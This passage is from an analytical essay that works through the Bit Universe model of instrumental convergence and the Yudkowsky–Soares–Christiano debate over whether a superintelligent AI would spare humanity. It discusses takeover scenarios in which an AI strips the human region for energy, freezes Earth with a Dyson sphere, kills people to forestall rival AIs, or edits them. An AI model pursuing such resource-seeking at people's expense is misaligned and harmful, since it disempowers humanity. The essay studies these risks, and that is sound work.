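Ten units of energy from $h$ are worth only 5, even though the agent could use them to set ten bits of weight 3, because it fills $b$ with 1s whether or not it can use $h$. Without $h$, it burns all of $a$ to do this. A unit of energy from $h$ lets it keep one bit of $a$, but that bit is still a 0, and flipping it takes a second unit. Every two bits of $h$ therefore add one 1 to $a$, which has weight 1.

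The pattern of 1s and 0s in $h$ makes no difference, because the agent gets the same energy from ten 1s, ten 0s or any mixture of them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest thinking of $h$ as the region where people live. People would presumably care a great deal about the pattern, but none of it is left after the tenth step.

### From all the fuel to all of the region

In the Bit Universe, the last bit of $h$ is as easy to burn as the first, but in a forest, some trees may grow on cliffs and take more energy to reach than they yield. Suppose four of the ten bits in $h$ each took two units of energy to burn and yielded only one. The agent would burn only the other six. Its best total would be 33, because 6 units from $h$ and 20 zeros elsewhere allow at most 13 1s. So the agent will strip the whole region only if each part yields a net gain by itself, not just the region on average.

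Every bit of $h$ is also fuel, whether it is 0 or 1. Thorstad restates the model so that the agent can burn only 1s, and a 0 counts as already spent. Under his rule, the agent in the example gets 6 units from $h$ and flips six bits of $b$. It has then taken all the available energy and has no reason to change the four 0s, since flipping one to 1 and burning it would only return the unit used to flip it. How much of a real region survives would therefore depend partly on how much of it the agent can use. Minsky's machine, which might turn the Earth into computers, could presumably use most of what it found.

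Thorstad thinks the conclusion about indifferent agents is plausible but not especially novel. As an example, he writes that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. He also points out that the argument is supposed to cover agents that do care about humanity, which in the Bit Universe means giving $h$ a positive weight.

The coffee comparison is a good one, but it leaves out quantity. Thorstad grinds only the beans he needs for his coffee, and he needs so few compared with the supply that most of the world's beans go unused, as in the first row of the table with four zeros. The Bit Universe proof shows that an equally indifferent agent with enough left to do would keep using beans until at most one remained.

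## How do weights, starting states and other supplies change the outcome?

So far the agent has had no reason to spare region $h$, because $h$ had weight 0. If $h$ has a positive weight, the agent loses something whenever it burns a 1 there, and it has to compare that loss with what the energy would gain elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show with a three-bit example that the agent should not always burn its regions in order of weight, starting with the one it values least.

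### Three bits

Bit $x$ is 1 with weight 2, and bit $y$ is 0 with weight 4. The original example gives only the order of the weights, so these values are invented. Each bit is in its own region, and the agent starts with no energy. If the agent does nothing, its weighted total is 2. If it burns $x$ and uses the energy to flip $y$, its total is 4, so it gives up the only bit that is 1.

If we add a third bit, $z$, which is 0 and has weight 3, the agent can burn $z$ instead, flip $y$ as before, and end with two 1s and a total of 6. The agent leaves $x$ alone, although it has the lowest weight of the three bits.

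When the agent burns a bit, it loses whatever that bit currently adds to the total. Bit $x$ adds 2, while $z$ adds nothing because it is still 0. The higher weight of $z$ would count only if the agent set $z$ to 1, which takes energy that adds more to the total when used on $y$.

In his 2024 paper, Thorstad summarizes the Bit Universe by saying that agents always strictly prefer to burn bits in lower-weighted regions if this lets them flip bits in higher-weighted ones. That follows from his version of the rules, in which only 1s yield energy, so bit $z$ is useless as fuel and the agent has to burn $x$. Under the original rules, burning a 0 also yields energy, so we can't tell from the order of the weights which bits the agent will burn.

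### The energy price

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the agent's behaviour may depend sensitively on the weights and the starting state, but give no general rule. We can derive one using shadow prices, a standard tool from economics. *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality*, a set of lecture notes, describes a firm that makes several goods from limited raw materials. The shadow price of a material is the extra profit that one more unit would bring, which is also what the firm would pay for that unit. The Bit Universe has only one material, energy, so we can define the energy price $p$ as how much one more unit of energy would add to the agent's best total.

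If we know $p$, we can consider each bit separately. We charge the agent $p$ for every unit of energy it uses and credit it with $p$ for every unit it gains. For a bit of weight $w$, its three options are then worth:

| Bit now | Leave it | Burn it | Flip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $w$ | $p$ | $-p$ |
| 0 | $0$ | $p$ | $w-p$ |

Comparing the entries in each row gives the rule:

- The agent keeps a 1 if $w > p$ and burns it if $w < p$.
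- It sets a 0 to 1 if $w > 2p$ and burns it if $w < 2p$.

The 2 is there because setting a 0 uses one unit of energy and also gives up the unit the agent could have gained by burning that bit. As long as energy has any value, leaving a 0 unchanged is never optimal.

The correct $p$ is the price at which the agent gains exactly as much energy as it uses. In the earlier worked example, $h$ has six 1s, four 0s and weight 0, region $a$ has ten 0s and weight 1, and region $b$ has ten 0s and weight 3. At a price of 0.4, the agent would set all of $a$ and $b$ to 1, which takes 20 units, but it would get only 10 units from $h$. At 0.6, it would burn all of $a$ and $h$, which yields 20 units, but it would need only 10 to set $b$ to 1. At exactly 0.5, burning a bit of $a$ is as good as setting it to 1. The agent can therefore burn $h$ and five bits of $a$, which yields 15 units, and use them to set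 $b$ and the other five bits of $a$ to 1. This is the plan found earlier, with a total of 35.

A plan found this way is always optimal. Let $U$ be its total and $E$ the energy it leaves unspent. Because the plan makes the best choice for every bit at price $p$, no other plan has a higher value of $U + pE$. If our plan leaves no energy unspent, then for any feasible rival with total $U'$ and unspent energy $E' \ge 0$,

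$$U' \le U' + pE' \le U$$

so the rival does no better. Hugh Everett's *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963) makes the same point about a very broad class of allocation problems. Any solution the method finds is a true solution, but it may not find one.

The price rule can fail in the Bit Universe because it treats bits as divisible, and they are not. If the same three bits have weights of 1 for $x$, 2.5 for $z$ and 3 for $y$, the best plan is still to burn $z$, flip $y$ and keep $x$, for a total of 4. But the agent keeps $x$ only at a price of 1 or less and burns $z$ only at a price of 1.25 or more, so no single price produces this plan. With two copies of each bit, the agent does best by burning both copies of $x$ and one of $z$, then flipping both copies of $y$ and the other $z$. That gives a total of 8.5, whereas keeping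 both copies of $x$ would give 8. The price rule is therefore only approximate at the margin, and the error is small in regions with many bits.

### Changing the example

The table starts with the worked example. The first four rows differ only in the weight of $h$, and the last two also change what is available outside $h$. An X marks a bit the agent has burned.

| Version of the example | Energy price | Final state of $h$ | Best total |
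|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of $h$ is 0 | 0.5 | Ten X | 35 |
| Weight of $h$ is 0.4 | 0.5 | Ten X | 35 |
| Weight of $h$ is 0.6 | 0.5 | Six 1s, four X | 35.6 |
| Weight of $h$ is 1.5 | 0.75 | Eight 1s, two X | 42 |
| Weight of $h$ is 0.6, and $a$ starts as ten 1s | 0.6 to 1 | Ten X | 40 |
| Weight of $h$ is 0.1, and there are two more 10-bit regions of weight 0 | 0.05 | Eight 1s, two X | 40.8 |

At a weight of 0.4, the agent values every 1 in $h$ but still burns them all, because each is worth 0.4 where it is and 0.5 as fuel. If the agent spared all six, its total would be 34.4.

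At a weight of 0.6, each 1 in $h$ is worth more than the energy it would yield, so the agent keeps all six. It still burns the four 0s, because setting them would be worthwhile only if the weight of $h$ were above 1. The starting state matters as much as the weight. The agent would have kept all of $h$ if it had started as ten 1s, and burned all of it if it had started as ten 0s. Region $a$, which the agent values more than $h$, loses eight of its ten bits, because they all started as 0s.

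At a weight of 1.5, setting a 0 in $h$ is a better use of energy than setting a 0 in $a$. The agent burns all of $a$ and two of the 0s in $h$, which gives it 12 units, enough to set all of $b$ and the other two 0s in $h$. With two more units, it could have set one of the 0s in $h$ that it burned and gained 1.5, so the price is 0.75 per unit.

The version in which $a$ starts as ten 1s will probably surprise most readers more than the others, because the agent is better off from the outset, yet $h$ does worse.

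The agent starts with a total of 13.6 instead of 3.6, but it can no longer burn the 0s in $a$ without losing value, because every bit of $a$ now contributes 1. It burns the four 0s in $h$ first, then the six 1s in $h$, which are worth 0.6 each. Together these supply exactly the ten units it needs to fill $b$. One more unit of energy would save a 1 in $h$, worth 0.6, and one unit fewer would force the agent to burn a 1 in $a$, worth 1. The plan is therefore the same for any value per unit of energy between 0.6 and 1.

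In the last version, the agent gives $h$ much less weight than in the previous one, but most of $h$ survives. Without the two extra regions, a weight of 0.1 would be far below the threshold of 0.5, and the agent would burn everything in $h$. The extra regions supply 20 units of energy without any loss of value to the agent. This is enough to set all of $a$ and $b$, so the only use left for energy is in $h$, where two units turn a bit that the agent would otherwise burn into a 1 worth 0.1.

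### How much energy from elsewhere is enough?

Energy from extra regions of weight 0 has the same effect as energy the agent holds at the start, so we can keep the weight of $h$ at 0.1 and raise the free supply step by step.

| Free energy from elsewhere | Final state of $h$ | Best total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ten X | 35 |
| 10 | Ten X | 40 |
| 16 | Six 1s, four X | 40.6 |
| 20 | Eight 1s, two X | 40.8 |
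| 24 | Ten 1s | 41 |

The first ten units equal everything that $h$ contains, but they save none of its bits, because the agent uses them to set the rest of $a$ to 1, gaining 0.5 per unit. The next six units save the 1s in $h$, one at a time. The last eight set the 0s in $h$ to 1, at two units per bit. Beyond 24 units, the agent has nothing left to do, so more energy has no value to it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a related point about the real world. They accept that a machine might find it easier to cool its computers in space, or to collect sunlight with solar panels in the asteroid belt. But they say that a large supply elsewhere is not enough to show that the machine will leave the Earth alone, since it may want both. The table supports them, and it also shows what Tipler's argument from abundance would need. The other supplies must be large compared with everything the agent could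 usefully do with them, and not just large compared with what people own. (In this model every further 1 in a region is worth as much as the first. Diminishing returns would lower the price sooner.)

Adding more work has the opposite effect to adding more fuel. If we add another region of ten 0s with weight 3 to the version in which $h$ has weight 0.6 and keeps its six 1s, the agent has 20 valuable bits to set. It burns all of $a$ and all of $h$ to set them, for a total of 60. If it spared the 1s in $h$, its total would be 54.6. The weight of $h$ is still 0.6, but each 1 in $h$ is now worth more than that as fuel.

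Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, names two kinds of error that could make an agent's goals dangerous. "Catastrophic underweighting" means the agent assigns much less disvalue to people's loss of power than it should. "Rapid swamping" means the agent values some other goal so much that a feasible amount of success at it outweighs that loss. In the Bit Universe, a weight of 0.4 is too low from the start, while a weight of 0.6 is adequate until the new region swamps it.

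Thorstad objects that nobody has given good reason to expect errors this large. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned in some sense, but harmless. The Bit Universe can't show how large errors are likely to be, because its weights are inputs. But it suggests that an error's size is hard to judge from the weight alone. The same weight of 0.6 protects the 1s in $h$ in one world but not in another, so a designer would also have to know what else the agent could do with the energy.

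### How much weight is enough?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares have a theorem for agents that care about a region, and it applies to the region model in general. Let $\Delta u_h$ be the difference between the agent's scores for the best and worst states of region $h$. As in Theorem 2, $u$ is the best total elsewhere without resources from $h$, and $b$ is a better plan that a cheap lunch in $h$ makes possible. Theorem 3 states that if

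$$U(b) > u + \Delta u_h$$

then every optimal strategy contains a non-null action in $h$. The proof takes the worst case. Even if the lunch leaves $h$ in its worst state, the agent gains more than $\Delta u_h$ elsewhere, and leaving $h$ in its best state could not have been worth more than that. *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, a summary by Alex Turner, then a doctoral student in computer science, labels this result the "defection threshold".

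In the worked example, $u$ is 30 and $U(b)$ is 35. The worst state of $h$ has no 1s and the best has ten, so $\Delta u_h$ is ten times the weight of $h$. The theorem therefore applies when the weight is below 0.5. This is a sufficient condition, and the agent goes on taking from $h$ at much higher weights:

| Weight of $h$ | The six 1s in $h$ | The four 0s in $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Agent burns all six | Agent burns all four |
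| 0.5 to 1 | Agent keeps all six | Agent burns all four |
| 1 to 3 | Agent keeps all six | Agent burns two and sets two |
| Above 3 | Agent keeps all six | Agent sets all four |

Thorstad distinguishes between taking some resources and taking enough to disempower humanity, and this distinction still applies when the agent cares about the human region. In his 2024 paper, he finds it neither surprising nor threatening that a very capable agent would sometimes drain resources from that region for the benefit of others, since most actors sometimes can and should move resources.

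A single non-null action satisfies Theorem 3, so the theorem doesn't determine how much the agent takes. In the Bit Universe, that depends on the weight. When the weight is between 0.5 and 1, the agent takes only bits that contribute nothing to its total, but just below 0.5 it takes everything. There is no intermediate stage in which it burns only one or two of the 1s, because they all have the same weight and the threshold for burning them stays at 0.5.

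Thorstad mainly replies that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the people who design the agent. They would naturally give $h$ a large weight, which he thinks would be simple to do. Resources would then flow into the human region from less favoured ones. In the table, when the weight of $h$ is above 3, the agent burns nothing there and uses four units of energy to improve it. This protection is also more reliable than the protection from a weight of 0.6. If $h$ has a higher weight than every other region, the agent can never gain by burning a 1 there, however much work it finds elsewhere, because no other use of the energy adds as much value as the 1 had.

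The exact thresholds depend on the rules. A commenter on Turner's summary objected to his description of instrumental convergence as proven, and wrote that a toy model leaves open how sensitive the result is to changes in the model and how relevant the model is to reality. We can test this sensitivity with Thorstad's rule that only 1s yield energy. The agent then can't use the 0s in $a$ as fuel, so its only source is the six 1s in $h$. Each of them lets it set a bit of $b$, which is worth 3. The weight at which the agent starts to keep those six 1s rises from 0.5 to 3, although the regions and their starting states are the same. So the model gives good reason to expect that some threshold exists, but we can't infer from its numbers where a real one would lie.

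### Valued regions are still remade

Region $h$ starts as six 1s and four 0s, and the agent changes it at every weight in the table. At low weights the agent burns the whole region, and at high weights it turns the region into ten 1s.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that this holds in general. Suppose $h$ has a positive weight and an optimal strategy leaves two 0s in it. The agent could then burn one and use the energy to set the other to 1. That would raise its total, so the strategy wasn't optimal. The same argument works if the two 0s are in different valued regions, so at most one 0 remains across all the regions the agent values.

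Their summary, that the agent consumes a region it doesn't care about and optimises one it does, is a little too neat. Because of the energy price, the agent can care about a region and still consume all of it, as it does at a weight of 0.4. But they are right that the agent doesn't leave the region alone, whether or not it cares about it.

Whether this is bad for the inhabitants depends on what they want. If they want as many 1s as possible, a high weight gives them that. If they like 0s, they lose all four at every weight in the table. A higher weight only makes the agent flip the 0s instead of burning them.

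People presumably want something more particular than either. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the agent to disappoint them, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, and because the agent pushes the world into an extreme state. For example, ten unburned bits can form 1,024 patterns, but the agent could leave the region only in one of the 11 that have at most one 0. If we drew the inhabitants' favourite pattern at random, the chance that it would be one of these 11 would be about 1%. With 100 bits, there are 101 such patterns out of roughly $10^{30}$.

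This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the agent's goal is drawn at random, which the theorems don't justify. Thorstad objects that the claims about human preferences, while interesting, go largely beyond what Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove, and this seems correct. Designers don't choose a goal at random, and if they chose well, what the agent counts as a 1 would be closely related to what people want. The proof does establish that a larger weight can't make up for a goal that rewards the wrong thing.

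*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar distinction between giving a machine some humanlike values and giving it all human values at a low weight. In their example, an AI with drives a bit like curiosity and conservationism might preserve humanity but edit it to suit itself, much as people who care about nature might still remove parasites and deadly mosquitoes. They also imagine a machine that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and repeats the same best day for ever. They don't think this case is likely, but use it to show how much one missing value could matter.

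They conclude that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target. They support this mostly by listing ways to miss it, which shows that there are many but not how probable they are. They concede that a machine might not need a complete list of human values, since its designers could make its goal whatever people are trying to do. They think humanity could solve this in principle, but not with present methods or in a hurry.

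Thorstad is more optimistic about machines' grasp of what people want. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model he calls far from the best available, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that a system can recognise what its instructions left out. It is weaker evidence about how the system would act, because answering a question about tumours is much easier than giving up a plan that would advance its goal.

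We can give the agent in the Bit Universe a better-aimed goal by having it score a bit of $h$ whenever the bit is in the state the inhabitants want, whether 0 or 1. Suppose they want $h$ just as it is. At a weight of 0.6, all ten bits are now worth more than the energy they would yield, so the agent leaves $h$ untouched and gets a total of 36. The proof that at most one 0 remains no longer applies, because it relied on the agent's preference for 1s.

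At a weight of 0.4, however, the agent burns the whole region even with this goal, since its total is 35 if it does and 34 if it doesn't. The inhabitants therefore need the agent's goal to include the right thing and to give it enough weight. They may also change their minds, and an agent whose goal specified today's pattern would go on enforcing it. This resembles another case in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, in which an AI governs people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.

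## Would the agent spare a region that is cheap to spare?

In the worked example, region $h$ raised the agent's best total from 30 to 35, so the agent had a good reason to take it. The Earth would matter far less to a machine that could work in space, because the Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Some people conclude that such a machine would leave the Earth alone. Others accept that a machine with no concern for people would use the Earth, but think even very slight concern would stop it, because it would give up so little by sparing them.

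### Resources elsewhere

Tipler argues that people and AIs have nothing to fight over, because people can live only in a thin layer of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs will have the whole universe to expand into. He compares the Earth to the East African Rift Valley, where humans originated before almost all of them left, and asks whether anyone wants to go back. The comparison gives his argument little support, because millions of people still live and farm in the Rift Valley, and its land remained useful after others found more elsewhere.

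Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that the agent can take from both places. They put the energy in the Earth's biomass on the order of $10^8$ joules per square metre of land, which comes to roughly $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ joules in total. The Sun gives off that much in about 40 millionths of a second. Tipler could fairly call this amount trivial, but the agent would still gain by collecting it if that took less energy than it yielded.

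Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, makes the same point with money. He imagines a machine that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would reduce the energy it collects by a fraction of about $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. He does give some money away, but Yudkowsky uses the comparison only to show that being able to afford something isn't a reason to buy it.

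An agent that builds the Dyson sphere could also ruin the Earth without touching it. Soares (2023) points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the biosphere would freeze if an AI with no concern for people took the sunlight, whether or not it wanted the biomass. The region model can't easily represent this, because its regions are independent.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's reply depends on the generous assumption that their agent can act in every region at every step, so it never has to choose where to work. Suppose a machine has five harvesters, each of which can collect 10 units a year from the asteroids or 3 from a forest. It sends all five to the asteroids. If it can build more, it sends those to the asteroids too, until there is no more room there. The asteroids therefore protect the forest as long as the machine is short of harvesters and has better places than the forest to send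 them.

A machine built on Earth would probably face these choices in the opposite order, because Earth's resources would be the first within reach. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), mentions oceans that could cool the machine's computers and matter that it could turn into space probes. Leaving these alone would slow the machine down, and distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach.

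### When plenty does protect

For an indifferent agent, there are two cases in which plenty elsewhere can remove the reason to strip a region. One is that the agent already has enough for everything it wants. In the Bit Universe this happened at 24 units of free energy, when the energy price fell to zero. The other is that extraction costs more than it yields, perhaps because the agent has exhausted the easy parts or could use the same equipment better elsewhere. (A region may also be worth more to the agent intact, for instance as a trading partner.)

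Yudkowsky doubts that a superintelligent machine would ever have enough resources. If training gives it a utility function with a hundred miscellaneous parts, he expects that more energy could always satisfy at least one of them slightly better. Suppose each part has a 95% chance of being fully satisfiable, independently of the others. The chance that all hundred are satisfiable is then $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. That chance could be much higher if the parts are not independent, because a training method that made one part satisfiable might do the same for all of them.

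Yudkowsky also makes a commercial argument that if an AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would count it as a failure and build another. This seems right about AIs that do too little to be useful. The argument is less convincing for an AI that works hard on the tasks people give it and doesn't want the rest of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky replies that training systems on harder and harder problems makes them more tenacious by default, but the region model can't show whether training has that effect.

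Even one unsatisfied want gives an indifferent agent a reason to take more, since it loses nothing it values by doing so. But that want may be very weak. If the agent has some concern for the region, that concern can be enough to spare it when extra energy is worth little to the agent, long before extra energy is worth nothing.

### What Theorem 3 requires

Theorem 3 gives the minimum strength such a concern needs to protect the region. The agent takes something from the region if doing so benefits its other plans by more than $\Delta u_h$, the most that the region's state can matter to it. In the worked example, a weight below 0.5 couldn't protect $h$.

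Consuming the Earth would add only a tiny fraction to the agent's total, but whether a tiny concern for people would be enough to prevent it depends on what we mean by a tiny concern. Suppose an agent's other projects produce value in proportion to the energy they get, and it cares about people "a billionth as much" as about those projects.

This could mean that the agent values a unit of energy spent on people a billionth as much as a unit spent on anything else. If so, by sparing the Earth's sunlight the agent would lose a billion times as much value as it gained, regardless of the Sun's size.

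Or it could mean that the agent values humanity's survival at a billionth of everything else it could achieve. Letting the sunlight through would sacrifice only about 0.45 billionths of that, so this agent would leave the gap. The other agent sounds similar but would not spare anyone.

### The shape of the utility function

We can make this more general. Suppose an agent has $R$ units of energy and divides them between its own projects, which get $x$, and the region, which gets $y$. If its utility is linear, it maximises

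$$x + wy, \qquad x + y = R$$

For each unit of resources the agent moves to the region, it gains $w$ in utility and loses 1. If $w$ is below 1, the agent gives the region nothing, however large $R$ is. The Bit Universe has this kind of utility.

Now suppose both uses have diminishing returns, so that the agent maximises $\ln x + w \ln y$. At the best division, the last unit must be worth the same in either place:

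$$\frac{1}{x} = \frac{w}{y}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y = \frac{w}{1+w}\,R$$

The region's share is $w/(1+w)$, which is almost exactly $w$ when $w$ is small. An agent with this utility and the Sun's whole output of about $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ watts would give the region the following amounts:

| Weight of the region | Power it gets | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | $3.8 \times 10^{17}$ watts | 2.2 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth |
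| 4.5 in 10 billion | $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ watts | The sunlight that reaches the Earth |
| 1 in a trillion | $3.8 \times 10^{14}$ watts | About 48,000 watts for each of 8 billion people |
| 2 in a quadrillion | $8 \times 10^{11}$ watts | About 100 watts for each person |

The 800 gigawatts in the last row comes from Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, which gives it as the power needed to keep 8 billion human bodies running. It leaves out the energy lost in producing food. In the third row, the planet would get less than 1/400 of its present sunlight and would freeze, but people could presumably live in heated, artificially lit habitats.

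The logarithm is unusually generous. Since $\ln y$ falls without limit as $y$ approaches zero, an agent with this utility would do almost anything to avoid leaving the region with nothing, even at a weight of one in a quadrillion. With the milder function $\ln x + w \ln(1 + y/k)$, the first unit that goes to the region has only a finite value, $w/k$. The region gets something only if this exceeds the value of the last unit in the agent's own projects, $1/R$, and therefore only if

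$$w > \frac{k}{R}$$

If $k$ is the Earth's present sunlight and $R$ is the Sun's output, the weight has to exceed 4.5 parts in 10 billion. Doubling the agent's resources halves the required weight. So abundance can protect people if the agent has some concern for them and its own projects have diminishing returns.

Both parts of the utility function matter. The table below gives the region's allocation at a weight of 0.01 for agents with 50 and 1,000 units of energy.

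| The agent's own projects | The region | Gets out of 50 | Gets out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 0 | 0 |
| Linear | Logarithmic | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Logarithmic | Linear | 0 | 900 |
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | 0.5 | 9.9 |

In the second row, the region gets a fixed amount that doesn't grow with the agent's wealth. In the third row, the agent uses its first 100 units for its own projects and gives the region the rest, because each further unit would add less value to those projects than the 0.01 it adds in the region.

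An agent that only counts paperclips belongs in one of the first two rows. Yudkowsky's agent with a hundred wants also belongs there in the long run, if its one insatiable want has constant returns. Its other wants would stop absorbing more energy, and the agent would spend almost all of any further supply on the insatiable one. The region might still be safe if its fixed amount of energy was enough to live on, but the agent wouldn't leave it more as the total supply grew.

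### What sparing people would cost

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares's essay and complained that it gave no quantities. He guessed that killing humanity could increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Yudkowsky's figure for the sunlight is within that range.

Christiano thought that an agent that spared the Earth would lose resources mostly through delay. Industrialising as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and he thought that keeping the Earth livable would slow a machine down by closer to a month than a year. If the accessible universe shrinks over a timescale of about ten billion years, a month's delay loses roughly one part in a hundred billion of it. He called the energy in the biosphere a rounding error by comparison.

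Sparing people might require more than leaving them alone. Yudkowsky and Soares note in their supplement that a gap in a Dyson sphere would have to follow the Earth round the Sun, although collectors closer in naturally orbit faster. The machine would also have to aim the collectors' waste heat away from the planet. Both would take extra engineering, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that it would be a large amount for a machine capable of building the sphere.

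Soares raised a different risk in his essay. People who had built one superintelligence could build another that might threaten the first, so the machine might find it easier to kill them than to watch them forever. Christiano answered that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make this risk negligible with much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter added that several superintelligent guards for every human would not use much more energy than the humans themselves.

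The two sides are therefore close on how much an agent would lose in the long run by sparing the region. Yudkowsky and Soares can agree that the loss would be negligible and still deny that a machine would accept it. In a related exchange, Soares granted that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI devoted a trillionth of its resources to satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way.

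In the short run, an AI could lose much more by sparing the Earth if it were competing with other AIs. Suppose two equally large AIs double in size every month and will eventually divide everything in proportion to their sizes. If one loses a month by protecting the Earth, it ends up with a third of the total instead of half, so it loses a sixth of everything rather than a hundred-billionth. Christiano considered such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. He also thought that weak AIs might kill many people during the takeover itself, and that some AIs might be too impatient to accept any delay.

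Soares replied that he didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, one of the strongest reasons to think the AI would lose much by sparing people no longer applies, and his prediction that it wouldn't spare them depends more heavily on it having no suitable concern for people.

### Whether the concern would exist

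Christiano thought that because sparing humanity would take so few of an AI's resources, even tiny preferences for or against human survival would outweigh the incidental gains from taking more. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, being kind to animals and honouring gods they don't believe in. He argued that AI preferences, like human ones, would probably be messy, and that a mind could come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it in many ways. He thought the chance of such concern could be as low as 50%, but not 10%.

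In the related exchange, he estimated that humans, the only example so far of minds as capable as ours, devote more than a millionth of their resources to the preferences of weaker creatures. He argued that it would be surprising if we could be confident that AIs would have a million times less kindness than that. He acknowledged that one example is weak evidence about minds in general, but he saw no strong argument on the other side to outweigh it.

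Soares objected that his essay was about a truly indifferent AI, and that Christiano was answering a question he had set aside. On that question, Soares thought that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it with human values. His essay *Niceness is unnatural* gives a reason. Human kindness developed as a by-product of evolutionary fitness and depends on many details of how people work. Those details would differ in a very different mind, and the result would probably be far from anything people would recognise as niceness.

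Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement makes a similar point with a pile of forty-one stones. Keeping such a pile at home would cost almost nothing, yet hardly anyone does, because people don't want one. Even a very rich agent couldn't buy every cheap thing there is to want, so low cost alone doesn't make any particular purchase likely.

This is a good answer to the claim that an AI would spare humans simply because doing so takes few resources. It is weaker against Christiano, who didn't treat human survival as a random choice from everything an AI might want. AIs learn from human writing, and people train them to be helpful. One participant made this argument about systems based on language models in the later debate over whether AIs would be "slightly nice", which resumed in 2024. Soares had already answered a similar suggestion by saying that an AI's ability to predict how a caring person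 would sound is little evidence that it cares. So the disagreement is partly about what training produces, and neither Theorem 3 nor the small amount of resources needed to spare humans bears on that.

### What the concern would be for

Even an agent that cares strongly about the state of region $h$ might not want to keep the people who live there. In Theorem 3, $\Delta u_h$ measures how much the region's state matters to the agent, but not which state it prefers.

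Diminishing returns don't solve this problem. Suppose an agent sets aside a billionth of its resources for "people", and values each unit of energy at 3 points if spent on existing humans and 5 if spent on edited humans. The choice is linear within that budget, so the agent spends all of it on edited humans. Soares similarly argued that an agent could avoid spending even a millionth of its resources on something if a slightly better alternative lay close by. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship.

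Christiano thought this misrepresented ordinary kindness. If people tried to help some creatures and learned that the creatures hated the proposed help, they would normally try something else. In the example, a kind agent would give edited humans no points if the existing humans objected to the editing. He meant concern for what particular beings want, which doesn't treat a more appealing being as a substitute. Another commenter on Soares's essay suggested that an AI might respect the boundaries of beings that already exist and leave them alone, without wanting to create more. That kind of concern wouldn't need a budget.

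Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement considers an AI that has picked up millions or billions of preferences, one of which leads it to spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish without safeguards, so that humanity dies the first time somebody wishes for its destruction. It might count almost all living things as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Or it might copy human minds into a simulation, where the first to master the system would rule the others permanently. The supplement presents these outcomes as illustrations, not predictions, and adds that the AI's other preferences would probably distort the one about people.

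The wish-granting case is a fair objection to a vague concern for preferences, but Christiano's reply still applies to some of the other cases. People who didn't want to live under a permanent dictator could say so, and an AI with the concern he described would take that into account. Soares answered that people might approve each step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. That outcome could be terrible, but it differs from the AI using people for fuel.

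Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI with the wrong goals might keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them. He gave this a probability of at least one in a thousand. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%. A commenter who also expected some cooperation from AIs first gave a 50% chance that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered this to perhaps 20%.

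Neither Soares nor Christiano thought that survival on a billionth of the available resources would make a takeover acceptable. Christiano wrote that a 10% chance of billions of deaths would be too high, and he also cared a lot about humanity building a flourishing civilisation. Soares said he had not thought much about whether people might survive on a spare asteroid, because losing the rest of the universe mattered much more to him.

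## When does trading or preserving pay better than stripping?

In the Bit Universe, a burned bit never grows back, and nobody in region $h$ can make anything, leave or fight back. The agent therefore loses no future income by using the region up. Real forests regrow, and people produce new goods every year.

Regrowth alone can remove the agent's need to strip $h$. In the worked example, the agent gave $h$ no weight and burned all ten of its bits for a best total of 35. Now suppose that one burned bit of $h$ recovers after every step, as long as some bit there is still unburned. The agent can burn only one bit of $h$ per step, so $h$ never runs out. In about 20 steps, the agent can set all of $a$ and $b$ to 1, for a total of 40, and leave ten usable bits in $h$, though not in their original pattern. It is indifferent to those ten bits and could equally well burn them at the end. It can reach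 40 without stripping $h$ only because it doesn't mind waiting.

### Trade in the region model

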